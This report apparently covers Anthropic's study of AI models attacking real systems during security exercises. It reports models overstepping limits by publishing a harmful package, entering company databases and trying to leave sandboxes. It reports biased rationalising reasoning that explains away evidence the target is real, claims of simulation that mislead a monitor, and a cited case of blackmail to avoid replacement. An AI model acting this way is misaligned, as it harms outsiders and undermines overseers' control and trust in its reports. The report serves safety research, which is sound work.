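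Mythos 5 spent about 1,300 more actions trying to register an account, including looking for money to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database. The model mistook the companies' scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

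An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when a timer shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated company. Nearly 500 actions later, it recognised the company's name, declared the machine out of scope and stopped.

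In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a setup error had disabled the command, and seven later attempts also failed. It then broke into a stranger's machine, collected more passwords and read one person's private information. It treated the machine as part of the exercise, though it never called its surroundings simulated.

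### How the diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents to a false belief. The prompt had said there was no internet access, so the models assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, although it already thought that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, regardless of what the model believed.

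By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In its September assessment, Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It also withdraws part of its July account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

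A model that says it is in a simulation may be sincerely mistaken. If so, we would expect it to change its mind and stop once the evidence against a simulation is good enough. Alternatively, the model may have reached the conclusion because it permits the task, in which case we would expect it to accept weak evidence for a simulation and explain away strong evidence against one. The statement may also have no effect on what the model does, so that it would have carried on whatever it said about its surroundings.

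Anthropic tested these possibilities on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning, but it also stopped transcripts partway to ask the models questions. It trusts these two methods most because researchers have the most experience interpreting their results. It also used resampling, which meant cutting a transcript at a chosen action, editing some of what the model had seen or written, and letting the model continue from there many times. Sometimes a second Claude model made up the results of the first model's commands. Language models also graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check every grade, so it trusts differences between conditions more than the rates themselves.

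### Signs of a sincere mistake

Mythos 5 mostly stopped when the evidence clearly showed that the system was real. In re-runs, Anthropic added a line to one program's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. The model never went ahead with its original upload in these re-runs, though in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It would have had no reason to do this if it were indifferent to real harm.

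The research model's behaviour also depended on whether it thought its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It never backed off when Anthropic made the company look fictional. Anthropic also tried supplying the opening of the model's reasoning. The model backed off in every run that began with a statement that the situation was real, in 14 per cent of runs with a neutral opening, and in none that began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

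The model would therefore have stopped reliably if it had stated that the target was real, but it seldom stated this unprompted. It may have stopped in the actual incident by luck. If every ten turns gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred turns about 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

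In another test, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. The model did so in every re-run within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of re-runs. The original exercise did not offer this option, which may have made the model more inclined to find another target.

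### Explaining the evidence away

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing fresh copies of it each result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of reality only three times, after about 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent of cases it described the result as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not raise the question.

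The research model classed 31 per cent of the evidence from its period of testing as a sign of the real internet, 38 per cent as a sign of a simulation and 24 per cent as ambiguous. Fresh copies of the model classed 66 per cent of the same evidence as a sign of the real internet. The original had some grounds for doubt, since a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

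These comparisons are not quite fair to the originals, because the fresh copies lacked the context that made a simulation seem likely. Suppose a prompt makes a model 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each new detail it sees is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The first detail cuts the odds of a simulation from 99:1 to 33:1, the second cuts them to 11:1, and after five the model is more likely to be on the real internet. The prompt can therefore excuse a model for misreading the first few details, but Mythos 5 went on for more than 1,800 actions.

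The details are not independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. But a model that explains them this way has to believe that somebody copied the internet for one exercise, and it should test so strange an idea. The research model did run tests, while Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically after reaching the internet.

The timing of Mythos 5's doubts also suggests bias. Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At a point shortly after it decided to upload the package, the model said they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent. It fell almost to zero after action 870, where the software replaced the session's long record with a summary, and was still near zero when the model published the package. After a second summary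 it rose to about 40 per cent and then settled near 30.

The evidence that the internet was real had been building up throughout, so a model weighing it fairly should have become less sure that it was in a simulation. The drop at the first summary may have occurred because the summary kept the conclusion and left out the doubts. This does not explain why the second summary had the opposite effect.

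Anthropic suspects that the models continued partly because of what they had already done. In re-runs, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40 per cent when it had taken three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The reminder was still in the record after those extra turns, so the only change was that the model had done more of the task.

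Two other tests produced weaker evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers just after a dangerous action and in 17 per cent after other actions. The figure rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. This may mean the model hides its doubts from people, but an invitation to write privately could also encourage it to speculate.

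The research model admitted bias more readily. When a question suggested that it had accepted the evidence for a simulation and explained away the rest, it at least partly agreed every time. In 28 per cent of its answers, it also reversed its conclusion and said that the environment was real. However, language models tend to agree with what a question suggests.

Similar reasoning can occur in tasks unrelated to hacking. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), AI agents assigned office work on behalf of employees, two of whom secretly refused to work with a colleague. Of the 135 agents that pursued this refusal, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for it. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim was not false.

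### Whether the statement did any work

In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work whether it was real or simulated. None of these steps was itself harmful, but the remarks suggest that the model did not think its plan depended on which it was.

Anthropic tested this by changing the evidence at two points: before the model had done anything harmful, and just before it decided on the upload. At the later point, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of re-runs, the same as before. Evidence that the environment was fake made no clear difference either. In one re-run the model wrote that this looked like the real registry or a very complete simulation,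 and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The single line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload, although this experiment, taken alone, suggests that what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings had no influence on what it did. Both results make sense if the model carried on whenever any chance of a simulation remained. In that case, its belief influenced its actions, but only certainty that the target was real could stop it.

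Recklessness of this kind would be a fault even in a model that weighed the evidence fairly. At one point a questioner asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. Suppose that solving the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real target costs *h*. Going on is then worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × *h*,

which is above zero only if *h* is less than 19. So the model should have gone on only if it thought that spreading harmful software to strangers was less than 19 times as bad as solving the exercise was good.

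The questioner then asked why it was continuing at all. Mythos 5 called its 5 per cent estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less. At 1 per cent, *h* could be as high as 99. The lower estimate made continuing easier to justify, though the model had seen no new evidence about the target. When it had admitted some chance of harm and was asked this question, it retreated to certainty in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7 per cent.

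Anthropic also examined the models' activations for beliefs that the models had not stated. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised the question. A second tool compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It found activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar sentences.

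The autoencoder also described some of Mythos 5's reassuring answers as rationalisation, for example as "building a justification for continuing". It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4 per cent. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only summarise the text. The autoencoder can also produce false descriptions. Even an accurate description that "the network is real" could reflect something the model had just read rather than something it believed. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

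The research model's own words gave a clearer sign of rationalisation. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it answered no 225 times. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. The autoencoder found stable signs of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210, so most of the evidence here comes from what the model wrote and did.

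### Real, but supposedly part of the exercise

Opus 4.7 relied on a different premise, that it was authorised to attack. When Anthropic questioned it during the attack, it agreed 89 per cent of the time that the target was a real operating company, and claimed 75 per cent of the time to have authorisation. When asked to choose between explanations, it gave an average probability of 47 per cent to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27 per cent to a system built for the exercise, and 25 per cent to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

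Adding evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the site in about 69 per cent of re-runs, and in 67 per cent after Anthropic inserted a record showing the business was several years old. A banner saying access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

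So Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission did influence its actions. But the model had no good reason for that belief, and it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of re-runs. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover them.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, 87 per cent of which treated the attacks as part of the exercise. When questioned later, it said 79 per cent of the time that its targets were built for the exercise, and otherwise that they were real systems taking part. Anthropic is less worried about this case, mainly because the model had tried eight times to end the exercise, but the company has not yet studied the incident in the same depth.

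### Trying the situation on other models

Anthropic gave other Claude models the same transcripts, ending just before the harmful decisions, and had each take one turn. At the point where Mythos 5 settled on the upload, Mythos 5 itself declined to proceed in about 23 per cent of re-runs, compared with about 85 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 100 per cent for Opus 5. But in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always proceeded. The test is limited because the other models were continuing work they hadn't started and might never have reached that point themselves.

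Anthropic therefore also built simulated tasks that models could attempt from the start. One is a security exercise that cannot be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic counts the runs in which a model does something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In another task, a model doing ordinary technical work cannot finish without trying to leave its sandbox.

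| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the security exercise. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often, by Anthropic's own figures, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do so. The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because another AI program ran each test and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

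In every run of the security exercise that caused severe harm, the model had called something about the situation fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the systems as real but the people on them as bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm.

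These environments really were simulated. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a supposed colleague's messages read as though a machine wrote them, a model has good reason to think nobody will come to harm. Anthropic cannot tell how many of the newer models' harmful runs came from such a correct inference and how many from biased reasoning. Anthropic still thinks a model should not treat aggressive actions as acceptable in a simulation, since the model may be unable to tell when it is in one.

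An earlier experiment found the opposite pattern, in which a model behaved worse when it said its situation was real. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in about 55 per cent of runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. Perhaps a model that suspects a test of its conduct has a reason to behave well, whereas one trying to win a hacking exercise may take "simulated" to mean that anything is allowed.

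Calling a setting simulated doesn't make other companies' models safe either. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) found that Grok 4.7 called a simulated lunar habitat a simulation far more often than its predecessor did, but still took lethal actions there.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident involving Mythos 5 on 4 August. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. Taraz and colleagues say the institute's report describes agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. This kind of reasoning can therefore occur even when testers connect a model to the internet on purpose.

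A model's claims that a system is simulated can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when it could not.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for a single cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one. It wrote 12 scenarios that tempt a model to rationalize crossing a limit, ran each five times, and had another model score the bias from 1 (best) to 10. Older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. The improvement was not steady. Mythos Preview scored about 2.4, and the later Mythos 5 scored about 4.

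Anthropic then searched the records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of episodes. The most common excuse, in 42 per cent of the flagged episodes for Mythos 5, was that the tests would not check whether the model had followed a rule. The rates did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding such reasoning.

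In about one in 4,000 episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes involved mock websites where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway, which was true. Since many training tasks are simulated, models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, and keep assuming this on the real internet.

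The clearest evidence about training comes from tasks designed to teach a model to respect limits. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

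It now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, with a bias score of about 5.2, and continued training it with a broader set of these tasks. The score fell to about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. This shows that such training can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show what caused that reasoning.

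Anthropic suspects that rewards for cheating also contribute to reckless behaviour. It simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. Mythos 5 was among the models that never attacked, so a tendency to cheat does not fully explain the incident involving Mythos 5.

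### Outside views and a change of wording

Some outsiders hold the people who set up the tests responsible. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security company ESET calls the July incidents a clear design fault, because models can reach the internet only if people give them access or the tools to get it. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of ImmuniWeb, who warns that a victim's criminal complaint could lead to prosecution.

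The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also points to a problem with the supply of tests, since one company built all four exercises. But it describes Mythos 5 as behaving exactly as instructed, on a false premise that the model defended against the evidence. The claim about the false premise fits the experiments better than the claim that the model did exactly as instructed. The prompt, which set no limits, told the model to find a flag, but nobody had told it to look for money or publish software to strangers.

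Anthropic accepts that the connection resulted from a failure of its own and its partner's checks, and says the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated. It also wants models to behave well when such checks fail. One of its new rules for testers is that prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

A claim about the environment gives the model no guidance if it turns out to be false. A model that reaches a website after reading that it has no internet access can conclude that the website is fake. An instruction not to use the internet applies whether or not the website is real, so the model does not have to decide which it is first. Wording alone is not enough, because Mythos 5 ignored a reminder about scope in most re-runs once it had taken three more turns. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to confirm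 that each exercise has a solution and to have a monitor that can stop a run.

Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has released the full Mythos 5 transcript, with light redactions, but not the others, which it says could identify the victims. It has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, see its transcripts and interview its employees. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

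METR has since published other work on Anthropic, but no findings from the investigation of the hacking incidents appear to have come out by 5 November. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on an internal company report from August. A METR study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research followed on 5 November, and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.
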